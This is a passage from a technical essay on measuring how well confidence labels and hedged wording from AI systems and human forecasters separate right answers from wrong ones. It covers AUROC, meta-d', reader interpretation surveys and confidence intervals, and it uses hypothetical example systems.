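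If A's developer announced that "low" means 95% and "high" means 99.9%, every figure in the table would stay the same, but a user who believed the announcement would be badly misled. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) shows that good discrimination does not guarantee a given level of accuracy. It audits two systems that choose among options supplied by other software and attach a probability to each. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.96, yet thresholds set from observed accuracy alone failed to deliver the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations.

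### Few levels, and most answers on one of them

Merging A's medium and low labels lowered its AUROC by five points. Before the merger, 27,000 pairs had a correct medium answer and a wrong low one, and 6,000 had the reverse. All 33,000 became ties, which count as half, for a net loss of 10,500 pairs out of 217,600. Merging high and medium instead would reduce AUROC more, to 0.70. Merging two labels with the same observed accuracy would not change it, so extra levels help only if they separate answers that differ in accuracy.

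Models that report numbers have much the same problem, because they use few distinct values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, two models used only multiples of 0.1, which allows at most 11 levels, compared with six on the study's word scale.

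In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) found the same crowding in 33 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of questions. AUROC still averaged 0.70 and reached 0.81 for the best model, so small differences near the top of the scale can be informative. The lowest AUROC was 0.50, for Gemma 3 1B, which gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of questions.

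It is less clear that more levels would help. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on two-way classification tasks. Their stated confidence had a median of only six levels, and 58% of cases typically shared one level. Asking for three decimals made the ranking worse in all six combinations of model and task tested. In one, the ranking measure fell from 0.936 to 0.580, when random scores would get a little over 0.6. This measure shows how well the scores separate the two classes, which is related to separating right answers from wrong ones but isn't the same. Asking the model ten narrower questions about each case and combining the replies statistically raised the median number of levels to 228, but improved the ranking in only 4 of 25 combinations.

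Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, obtained finer confidence scores without asking the model for them. Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on a set of film reviews, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. The researchers computed an average score from the probabilities the model had assigned to every possible digit. This produced at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets but raised average AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670, so breaking most of the ties apparently added very little information.

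The finer scores gave users more choice of threshold. With the eight original values, users could reject 23.6% of the film reviews and get 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but the next threshold required rejecting 39.7%. With the finer scores, they could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1%.

Ties can also distort a score through the way evaluators draw a curve. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, and compared methods by the area underneath. One method put each question to the model four times and used the agreement among the replies, so it had very few thresholds. When the researchers joined the points with straight lines, this method came first of five, with 0.808. When they used steps, it came last, with 0.683. By convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every answer is rejected, so a straight line to that end point credits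 the method with accuracies that no threshold delivers. They recommend steps. (AUROC's half-point for ties also amounts to a straight line on its own curve, but there the line is exactly what random tie-breaking would earn.)

Cacioli ran into a similar problem when splitting each model's confidence at its median into "high" and "low". When ties at the median counted as high, 31 of 33 models passed a test of whether their confidence was usable, but 28 failed when ties counted as low.

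### Separating monitoring from skill

A low AUROC might mean that a system is bad at judging its own answers, or that the task gave it little to judge by. Psychologists try to separate these explanations with signal detection theory, which they developed for experiments where each item is one of two kinds. For example, in one task for language models, Servajean and Servajean deleted a "the" from about half the sentences, and the model had to decide whether a word was missing.

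The theory treats the evidence on each sentence as a number drawn from one of two bell curves of equal width, one for intact sentences and one for altered ones. The model answers "missing" if the number is above some cutoff. Its skill is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of altered sentences that the model catches, $F$ is the share of intact sentences that it wrongly flags, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, $d'$ is about 2. A model that flags sentences more readily has a lower cutoff, which raises both $H$ and $F$ but leaves $d'$ unchanged.

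The model should be confident when the evidence is far from the cutoff and doubtful when it is close. For any value of $d'$, the theory predicts how well an ideal judge's confidence would separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Meta-d' reverses this calculation. It is the $d'$ an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence reports. The ratio of meta-d' to $d'$, called the M-ratio, is 1 if the model's confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers, and lower if some of that evidence is lost.

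AUROC does not adjust for skill in this way. Under the theory, a judge with perfect monitoring and no bias towards either answer has an AUROC of about 0.66 when $d'$ is 1 (69% correct) and about 0.80 when $d'$ is 2 (84% correct).

Servajean and Servajean found this effect in practice. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on the missing-word task, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on telling spoken sentences from written ones. Each model answered at least 10,000 items per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with $d'$. GPT-5's AUROC differed between tasks, but its M-ratio did not significantly. Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC on spoken and written sentences than DeepSeek had on positive and negative texts.

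### Why meta-d' fails for open-ended questions

Most questions that people ask an AI system do not have this form. A system asked who wrote a certain novel is not telling two kinds of item apart. It always gives a name, which is either right or wrong. $H$ and $F$ are therefore undefined, so there is no $d'$ to divide by.

Treating "correct" and "wrong" as the two kinds of item and high confidence as the response does not repair the M-ratio, because the resulting $d'$ measures the same thing as meta-d'. System A labelled 66% of its correct answers and 16% of its wrong answers high, which would give a $d'$ of 1.43, but this number already measures how well A's confidence separates right from wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that the ratio must therefore come out near 1, and that departures from 1 mostly reflect unequal spreads in the confidence of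 right and wrong answers. Cacioli had used the M-ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew those results.

Dai and Wang make the same substitution, computing $d'$ from confidence and correctness, so their M-ratios don't show how much of a model's task skill is reflected in its confidence. This weakens their best-known finding, which is that among scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100, every model had its highest M-ratio on 0–20. GPT-5.2 had an M-ratio of 0.95 on 0–20 and 0.92 on 0–100, while LLaMA-4-Maverick had 0.89 and 0.82. Their meta-d' values, which do measure discrimination, also peaked on 0–20. However, they counted confidence as high only if it was above 90% or 95% of the scale. Only the top value qualifies on 0–5, while several do on 0–100, so some of the difference between scales may come from the placement of the threshold.

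### A ranking that depended on the grader

For open-ended questions, Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with mutual information divided by the entropy of correctness. In the July 2026 version of the study, four small open models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (settings for how random the output is), for 224,000 trials in all. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence signal, sorted it into eight ordered bins, and corrected for small samples with 2,000 shuffles.

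In the earlier version, ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Then Cacioli checked the automatic grader against 1,200 human judgments. The grader compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and often marked a correct answer wrong when it was inside a longer sentence. It had marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong but only 26% of another's, because some models are much wordier. The new grader also accepts an answer that contains a listed one.

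| TriviaQA questions, temperature 1 | Accuracy, old grades | Accuracy, new grades | Uncertainty removed, old | Uncertainty removed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral fell from first place to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1 to −0.8 on these questions and was zero on a second set, Natural Questions. The paper's summary calls Gemma the least informative model on both sets, but Mistral ranks last on the second in the paper's figures.

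Random grading mistakes would have made Mistral's confidence look less informative than it was. The old grades made it look more informative, so the mistakes must have been linked to the confidence signal. Answer length could explain the link if it affects both an answer's average token probability and the chance that a correct answer is marked wrong.

Cacioli's earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), had already reported that the grader missed 30% of correct answers, but argued that this did not affect the order of the conditions, because a question would draw the same wordy answer at every temperature. That may be true, but the argument does not apply to comparisons between a wordy model and a terse one. Even with the new grader, about 18% of rejected answers are correct, and this rate varies by a factor of 2.4 between models.

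The correction strengthened one finding. If a user keeps only the most confident half of the answers, accuracy rises by 26 points for the Llama base model but only 17 for Gemma, and the four gains rank in the same order as the mutual information scores. AUROC gives the same order, so in this study the more elaborate measure, mutual information, didn't change any conclusion about which model was better.

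Recording errors can be as damaging as grading errors. Cacioli also reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence tended strongly to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. This result came from 71 free-text items that the model declined to answer. The software logged them as confident and then marked them wrong. For another model, 980 of 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50 that the software filled in when it found no number. AUROC doesn't require the evaluator to map labels to numbers, but it does require correct grades and labels that the system actually gave.

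### Comparing systems of different accuracy

Psychologists long assumed that measures like gamma do not depend on how good people are at the task. Vuorre and Metcalfe note that an influential 1984 article recommended gamma partly for this reason. Rahnev (2024) tested 17 measures because researchers had mostly assumed such properties without checking them. Servajean and Servajean report that Rahnev found the M-ratio a good default, but they add that recent work has challenged its independence from skill too.

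AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy if the proportions of correct answers labelled high, medium and low stay the same, and so do those of wrong answers. Under that condition, System A's AUROC would still be 0.80 if its accuracy were 95%, but the share of uncertainty removed would fall from 0.24 to 0.18. Dividing mutual information by the entropy therefore doesn't make it independent of accuracy.

But as a system improves, the kinds of mistakes it makes usually change. With better evidence, it may spot its errors more easily, as the ideal judge does. Or the obvious errors may disappear first, leaving only near misses, which are harder to spot. The 2026 studies don't show which effect is stronger. Among Dai and Wang's six models, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher AUROC, but among Cacioli's four, on TriviaQA, they tended to have a lower one.

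Discrimination is also hard to measure in very accurate systems because they make few errors. When Cacioli gave 20 models a set of 452 two-option questions, half the models made fewer than 35 errors, and DeepSeek-R1 made six. With only six wrong answers, relabelling one can shift AUROC by several points.

The way models are asked for their confidence also affects measured discrimination. The same 20 models gave confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU and, in a different task, chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUROC on MMLU had almost no relation to how well their keep-or-withdraw choices tracked correctness (a rank correlation of −0.07). The task changed along with the format, so the format may not be the only cause. When the task and format stayed the same and only the sample of MMLU questions changed, the models' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.88 across samples.

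An evaluator ranking systems on AUROC should give them all the same questions, labels and prompt. The ranking will then show which system's labels better separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions. If the systems differ much in accuracy, it won't show which is better at judging its own answers.

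## Scoring labels by what readers take them to mean

An evaluator who needs a number for "high" can ask readers what probability they take it to mean. The argument for doing so is that systems attach labels to answers so that readers know how far to trust them, and readers act on what they take a label to mean. The score should therefore count a misleading label as the system's error.

The first step holds for a chatbot but not for every system. A company might use software that sends every low-confidence answer to a human checker. Nobody reads the label in that case, so only discrimination matters.

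There is some evidence for the second step. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, asked experienced intelligence analysts how likely certain events were, before and after they read a report on the subject. The analysts also said what probability the report implied. They changed their own probability in 190 cases, and in 153 of those they moved it towards the report's. In the other 37 they moved it away, and 32 of those moves made them more accurate, so they must have learned something from the report besides its forecast. People who read an AI system's answer may also discount a "high" if the explanation beside it is poor, and a score for the label alone would not measure that.

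The third step depends on how much a user loses by misreading a label. Suppose a user loses 1 unit by checking an answer and 5 units by relying on a wrong one. Checking is worthwhile if the answer has less than an 80% chance of being right. In the running example, a user who reads "high" as 90% will leave System B's 800 high-confidence answers unchecked and lose 1,200 units on the 240 mistakes among them. Checking them all would have lost 800 units. The same reading works well for System A, where the user loses 250 units on 50 unchecked mistakes instead of 500 units by checking every high-confidence answer.

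*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as calibrated if its text enables a reader to make calibrated forecasts on related questions. This definition depends on the reader, so a model can be calibrated for doctors but badly calibrated for their patients. An evaluator therefore has to specify the readers, and the natural choice is the people who will use the system.

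The system may not always be at fault when readers misunderstand a label. If the developer prints a scale beside every label and a reader ignores it, the reader is partly to blame. If nobody told the system how its readers understand "high", the developer is arguably at fault. Who is at fault makes no difference to a user deciding whether to rely on the labels.

### When readers disagree

Suppose $n$ readers assign a label the probabilities $r_1,\dots,r_n$, with average $\bar r$, and the label's observed accuracy is $a$. The average squared miss is

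$$\frac1n\sum_i (r_i-a)^2=(\bar r-a)^2+\operatorname{Var}(r).$$

A system can remove the first term by using a word whose average reading matches its accuracy, but the second term remains as long as it uses that word, because no single accuracy can match both a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% and one who takes it to mean 80%. To reduce the second term, the developer would have to choose words that readers interpret more consistently, or add a number.

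The same algebra applies to a single answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when readers interpret a phrase differently, the expected Brier score equals the score of their average reading plus the variance of their readings. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "I believe the answer is apple", which one person could reasonably read as 30% and another as 70%. If the answer is right, the two readers' squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.29. The average reading of 50% scores 0.25. An evaluator who averages the readings first therefore gives the system a better score than the readers would give it on average.

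Yeh and colleagues prefer a measure that treats disagreement among readers in the opposite way. They fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1) to the readings of an answer, treat the curve as a belief, and calculate how far it would shift on learning whether the answer was right. They then multiply the shift by a number that grows as the readings agree more closely. In one test, wrong answers that nearly all readers found confident scored 2.93, and wrong answers with widely scattered readings scored 0.49. The two groups' expected Brier scores were much closer, at 0.68 and 0.56.

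This treats a divided audience like one person with a weak opinion. Averaging each reader's Brier score is easier to defend, because a wrong answer misleads someone who reads "surely" as 95% just as much however other people read it. Some disagreement does no harm. In the checking example, readers who take "high" to mean 85% and 95% make the same decision, while one who takes it to mean 75% makes a different one.

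### Fourteen political documents

The probability readers take a word to mean can come from a survey on isolated words, but context changes how people read those words. For *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues had people read the forecasts in their original context. Their inferred probability method was meant for political forecasts, such as one that gave an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of winning a seat.

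They applied it to fourteen documents: nine from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. First they listed every event that a document forecast unconditionally, keeping its wording even where it was vague. Readers with professional experience then wrote down the probability that the document implied for each event, setting aside their own beliefs. Three people read all fourteen documents and three more read the two Estimates. The researchers averaged the readers' probabilities.

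Other people judged whether the events had happened. They did not see the documents or the readers' probabilities, and the researchers had removed any sign of whether a document expected the event. One judge's verdict was enough if no other judge contradicted it. The judges resolved 187 of the 237 events, finding that 115 had happened and 72 had not.

The readers agreed fairly well. Their intra-class correlation, which is 1 if everyone gives identical numbers, was 0.70 for the three who read everything and 0.62 for the six who read the Estimates. But one reader's probabilities averaged 71.1% and another's averaged 61.9%. About 61.5% of the resolved events happened, so the documents would look overconfident by about ten points if scored with the first reader's probabilities and almost unbiased if scored with the second's.

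Lehner and colleagues averaged the readers' probability estimates and found good calibration. When they grouped these forecasts by rounding to the nearest tenth, the average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.11. Discrimination looked poor. The average probability was 0.744 for events that happened and 0.517 for those that didn't, so on average the documents led readers to judge even the events that didn't happen as slightly more likely than not.

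Two checks supported the method. When two judges both gave a verdict, they agreed only 79% of the time, but a statistical correction for their mistakes barely changed the results. The second check was for hindsight, since readers of old documents might know what had happened. For three newer documents, readers gave their probabilities at the start of the forecast period. Calibration was about the same as for older Stratfor documents on the same regions (gaps of 0.13 and 0.15), and the difference between the probabilities given to events and non-events was larger, at 0.37 against 0.15. Hindsight would have made that difference larger for the older documents. But 14 of the 23 non-events in the newer documents came from one forecast for Sudan, which gave them an average probability of 0.075, so the two sets may not have been equally hard.

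### Does selective reporting excuse poor discrimination?

Lehner and colleagues argue that discrimination is not very informative for such documents because the analysts who write them choose what to forecast. They leave out the obvious and write more about what they expect to happen than about what they don't. As a result, 61% of the resolved forecasts were between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers compare this to a forecaster who assigns probabilities to 100 events but reveals only ten of them, all close to 0.75. Even if those ten were perfectly calibrated, they would show almost no discrimination.

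The argument is sound as far as it goes. For perfectly calibrated forecasts with average $\bar p$, the expected difference between the average forecast for events and for non-events is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

If all the published forecasts are close to one value, the variance is close to zero, and so is the difference. The analysts may therefore be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones even if their published forecasts discriminate poorly. Poor discrimination still matters to the documents' readers, who have only the published forecasts.

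Selective reporting also affects the good calibration result. If authors choose which forecasts to report only by their probability, calibration at each level stays the same. But Lehner and colleagues say that authors favour perplexing issues, and perplexing events labelled "likely" may happen less often than ordinary events with the same label. Good calibration is also less impressive when forecasts cluster around similar probabilities, because it then requires little more than knowing how often such events happen.

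The documents' discrimination wasn't as bad as it looked. The researchers emphasized a mean absolute error of 0.356, which they called high because anyone can get 0.5 by always saying 50%. This is the plain-distance score that rewards exaggeration, and declaring every event certain to happen would have scored 0.385. They also report the two parts of the Brier score that depend on the forecasts, which are miscalibration (0.018) and resolution (0.066, or about 0.057 after correcting for the small sample). Resolution was thus at least three times the miscalibration. The implied Brier score is about 0.19, clearly better than the 0.237 from always forecasting the base rate.

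Selective reporting is less of a problem in tests of AI systems, where the evaluator usually chooses the questions and the system has to answer all of them. The problem returns if the system can decline to answer, or if the evaluator scores only the answers that contain a hedge.

### Reports against a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner used the method to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which members of the US intelligence community traded points on whether events would happen. The market price served as a probability. The researchers drew 99 questions from 41 reports. Of these questions, 71 were precisely worded and 28 were deliberately vague. Five analysts who didn't take part in the market inferred the probabilities the reports implied, with one to four analysts assessing each question.

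The market did better, with a mean absolute error of 0.302 against 0.416 for the reports. Later news might have helped it, because the researchers posted the questions 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead was smaller after longer delays, and the reports' error fell only to 0.394 when the readers updated their interpretations for current events.

Both sources gave events too high a probability. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so saying 0% every time would have given an absolute error of about 0.18, lower than either source's. The researchers report that the same source did better on the Brier score, so the comparison doesn't depend on this flaw in absolute error.

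The reports' miscalibration was 0.097, much worse than the 0.018 in the earlier study. Of 24 events that readers put at around 70%, eight happened. The researchers found no obvious explanation. One possible cause is that readers didn't lower their probabilities enough when the researchers turned broad statements into narrow questions. For example, a report might warn of "widespread internal violence", while the question asked about a clash with at least 100 deaths in a week. But the vague questions, which kept the reports' language, had about the same error as the precise ones (0.427 and 0.412).

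It is also unclear how much of the error to attribute to the reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with two or more readers, some readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 points. The readers had also written down their own forecasts first, and these may have influenced how they interpreted the reports. To test this, Stastny and Lehner checked whether a reader's forecast and interpretation fell on the same side of the readers' average interpretation. The two were on the same side 61% of the time, where 50% would indicate no influence. Stastny and Lehner considered this a small effect.

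The influence of readers' own opinions distorts the score if the aim is to measure what a report's authors believed. It is part of the result when measuring what readers take away, because ordinary readers have opinions too. But the score then depends on the readers as well as the report, and different readers might have given the same report a better score. The readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, had an error of 0.371, which was lower than the error of the forecasts they attributed to the reports.

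The researchers tried both averaging the scores of each reader's probability and scoring the readers' average probability, and found essentially the same results. The two methods must give identical absolute errors, because absolute error rises in a straight line as the probability moves away from the outcome. Their Brier scores differ by the variance of the readers' probabilities. If two readers are 50 points apart on a question, averaging their scores gives a Brier score 0.0625 higher than scoring their average probability.

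### Treating each phrase as a distribution

Instead of reducing a survey to averages, an evaluator can keep the whole spread of answers. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase by a beta distribution. "Maybe", for example, could be a broad hump centred on 0.5. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who trained models to report low, medium or high.)

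The adapted ECE divides the scale from 0 to 1 into 100 narrow bins. Each answer counts in every bin rather than just one, with a weight equal to the share of its phrase's distribution that falls there. The observed accuracy in a bin is the weighted share of correct answers. The adapted ECE is the average gap between this accuracy and the bin's probability, with each bin weighted by its share of all the distributions combined. If every phrase stands for a single number, the result is the same as ordinary ECE.

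The method gives smoother curves, but it also counts disagreement among readers as miscalibration. System A's "medium" answers are right 60% of the time. Suppose readings of "medium" are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 and no other label's readings fall in that range. The average reading matches the accuracy, so the label's ordinary ECE is zero. In the adapted version, the observed accuracy is 60% in every bin from 0.5 to 0.7, so the average gap between reading and accuracy is 0.05. The label also looks underconfident in the lower half of its range and overconfident in the upper half, solely because readers disagree about what it means.

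Wang, Lam and colleagues collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital. The two scans in each pair were at most 12 hours apart, so the more detailed CT report could serve as the truth. A language model extracted the conditions and certainty phrases from the reports, and a survey of 142 radiologists supplied the distribution of probabilities for each phrase. The radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used "likely". Some of this miscalibration may be real, but the spread of the distributions produces the same pattern, and mistakes in the CT labels can too. The language model was right about 88% to 91% of the time on a hand-checked sample of CT reports.

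Differences between medical conditions are harder to explain this way. The radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection.

Wang, Lam and colleagues then recommend different words. For every pair of phrases, they calculate how much the ECE would change if the writer replaced the first with the second. They minimize the total of these changes by solving an optimal-transport problem, a standard method for finding the best way to turn one distribution into another. The solution redistributes the uses of each phrase over the available phrases, and might, for example, change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". An adjustable penalty discourages solutions that greatly change how often each phrase appears, because a radiologist who always wrote "maybe" could be well calibrated but useless.

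For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the method's advice was to write "may" instead of "present" and "likely". For atelectasis, it was to write "may" instead of "absent". (A caption in the paper has "present" rather than "absent", but replacing "present" with "may" would lower the radiologists' confidence, which was already too low.) Nobody has yet tested whether radiologists would follow such advice.

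Changing the words, unlike changing the numbers in a mapping, changes what readers see, so better calibration afterwards is a real improvement for them. But the method uses only the phrase the writer chose, so it can't tell which uses of "likely" were wrong. It therefore doesn't improve discrimination, and it weakens it when it merges phrases that had different accuracies. It also calculates the effect of each replacement separately, although the effect of several together may not be the sum of their separate effects.

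The researchers also tested language models from 2024 on science questions (SciQ) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They compared two sets of phrases and distributions, one from a survey of 123 people, mostly students, and one generated by GPT-4o.

| ECE | SciQ, survey | SciQ, GPT-4o's set | TruthfulQA, survey | TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
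| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Wang, Lam and colleagues conclude that it works better to let a model propose its own phrases and use its own distributions for them. That may be true if a computer uses the result. But people who read the answers don't know GPT-4o's distributions, so the relevant figure for them is the one from the survey, which is up to about twice as high. The two sets also contain different phrases, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the numbers alone.

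With GPT-4o's set, replacing phrases cut the three models' ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.22–0.28 to 0.04–0.10. Their Brier scores fell to 0.21. The models were right on about a third of these questions, so always forecasting each model's own accuracy would have scored 0.22–0.23. The new wording removed most of the overconfidence, but the resulting labels did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

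### Letting software do the reading

People can't read every answer in a large test, so researchers use software to turn hedged text into a number. The simplest software looks up each phrase in a table of values. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled values for 115 phrases from earlier studies of people, and averaged the values when an answer contained several phrases. The scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

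AUROC needs only the order of the labels, but with 115 phrases that order comes from the table. A model that consistently used two phrases in the opposite order from people would lose points, and scoring it by its own usage would hide the problem. Duan and colleagues also fitted values to the models' results, and those values reflect the model's record rather than what readers understand.

A table can't handle a sentence such as "If memory serves, he would have been 20", so Tao and colleagues trained a small language model to read whole sentences. They had larger models write answers at five levels of confidence, then paid online workers to rate how confident 10,000 of those answers sounded. Each answer received five ratings from 0 to 100. They measured each mapper's mean squared error against the average rating. The square root of that error is a typical error in points.

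| Mapper | Mean squared error | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human ratings | 50.7 | 7 |
| Small model trained on the intended confidence levels | 85.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 183.2 | 14 |
| GPT-5, with an earlier prompt for rating decisiveness | 278.4 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini, with the same earlier prompt | 385.4 | 20 |

These errors would probably be larger for real readers. For each intended level of confidence, the researchers averaged the ratings from workers who had followed the instructions, then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that average. This left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others must have come from people who read the sentence differently. Only 64 of the 1,622 sentences in the final test set were written to sound highly confident. Evaluators need such sentences most, because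 models often answer without hedging.

Even an error of seven points matters when scores are close. A mapper that rates every sentence seven points too high can change a system's ECE by up to 0.07. That is too small to explain the largest differences Tao and colleagues found. On short factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.54 with an ordinary prompt and 0.20 with one asking it to hedge if unsure. GPT-5's ECE went from 0.471 to 0.467, a difference that could easily come from the mapper.

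Yeh and colleagues used three small language models in place of human readers and found a correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings. But correlation doesn't detect a constant shift, so the models could match people's ratings this well and still rate everything ten points too high. There is reason to expect some shift, since Petridis and colleagues found that people's average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 85, while language models' averages added up to about 96. An evaluator who uses a language model as the reader should check it against people for bias as well as correlation.

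Scores can also differ because studies give raters different instructions. Tao and colleagues told their workers to rate a refusal to answer as 0. Yeh and colleagues told their models to give a score near 100 if a sentence firmly said that there wasn't enough information. The same sentence could therefore get opposite scores even if the workers and the models understood it the same way.

### Scoring without choosing one mapping

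If readers disagree and mappers make errors, an evaluator can assign each label a range of probabilities and report the best and worst scores those ranges allow. For example, a survey might suggest that "high" could mean anything from 0.75 to 0.95, "medium" 0.5 to 0.7, and "low" 0.1 to 0.4.

The best and worst scores can be calculated directly, without searching through the mappings, because the assigned numbers affect only the miscalibration part of the Brier score. Each label's penalty, $w_k(p_k-a_k)^2$, is smallest at the allowed value closest to its observed accuracy $a_k$ and largest at the end of the range farthest from it. System A's three accuracies (90%, 60% and 25%) all lie within their ranges, so its best score is 0.1545, the same as with a fitted mapping. Its score is worst when "high" is read as 0.75 and each of the other labels as either end of its range, which adds 0.01875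 to the best score.

System B scores best when readers take high to mean 0.75, medium 0.62 and low 0.4, and worst when they take the labels to mean 0.95, 0.5 and 0.1. The table adds two more hypothetical systems, D and E, which are also right on 680 of the 1,000 questions.

| | High, correct / total | Medium, correct / total | Low, correct / total | Brier score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 450 / 500 | 180 / 300 | 50 / 200 | 0.155–0.173 |
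| System B | 560 / 800 | 93 / 150 | 27 / 50 | 0.219–0.278 |
| System D | 440 / 500 | 180 / 300 | 60 / 200 | 0.167–0.186 |
| System E | 195 / 200 | 410 / 500 | 75 / 300 | 0.142–0.203 |

System A's worst score is better than B's best, so A wins under every allowed mapping. Its lead must therefore come from its labels. B's best score is slightly worse than the constant forecast's 0.218, but some mappings would put B ahead if the range for "high" started at 0.73 instead of 0.75. The gap between B's best score and the constant forecast is also well within what chance could produce on 1,000 answers, and the ranges don't account for chance.

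If the same people read both systems, the evaluator should use the same mapping for both and look at the range of the difference between their scores as well as the two separate ranges. A and D use each label equally often, and their Brier scores differ by $0.02(p_{\text{high}}-p_{\text{low}})$ in A's favour. This difference lies between 0.007 and 0.017 within the allowed ranges, so A scores better under every allowed mapping. The separate ranges for A and D still overlap because A's worst score and D's best come from different mappings. If the systems have different audiences, who may read "high" differently, the same mapping needn't apply to both and the overlap leaves the result open.

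The comparison between A and E is undecided even with a shared mapping. E separates right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.83 against A's 0.80, but its medium answers are right 82% of the time. Whatever the other two labels mean, A has the better Brier score if readers take "medium" to mean 0.61 or less, and E has the better score if they take it to mean 0.65 or more. A better survey of how people read "medium" might settle the comparison, but more test questions wouldn't.

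Overlap like this is more likely when the ranges are wider, when the systems' resolutions are closer, and when the systems differ more in how often they use the labels people disagree about. It also depends on the score. Over the same mappings, A's ECE runs from 0 to 0.135 and B's from 0.047 to 0.24. The two fixed mappings compared at the start are both within the allowed ranges but give different calibration rankings, so the evaluator can say that A has the better Brier score but not which system is better calibrated.

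## Estimating a mapping from graded answers

An evaluator with enough graded answers can use them, instead of a reader survey, to assign each label a probability. These probabilities help anyone who can translate the labels before acting on them, such as a developer who prints a percentage beside each one.

Many tests are much smaller than the 1,000 questions in the running example. Hypothetical System F answers 100 questions and gets 58 right.

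| Label | Correct / total | Observed accuracy | 95% interval (Wilson) | Smoothed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 / 40 | 60% | 45–74% | 59.5% |
| Medium | 28 / 40 | 70% | 55–82% | 69.0% |
| Low | 6 / 20 | 30% | 15–52% | 31.8% |

The simplest mapping assigns each tier its observed accuracy, but "medium" would then map to a higher probability than "high". The intervals are wide enough that this reversal could easily be due to chance.

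The textbook interval for a label with $n$ uses and observed accuracy $a$ is $a\pm1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations and found that it is too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a label is right three times out of three, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which with $z=1.96$ is

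$$\frac{a+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For three right answers out of three, Wilson's interval runs from 44% to 100%. The choice of formula matters less with more data. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), 264 successes in 300 trials give an interval of 84.3–91.7% with the textbook formula and 83.8–91.2% with Wilson's.

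### Smoothing and shrinkage
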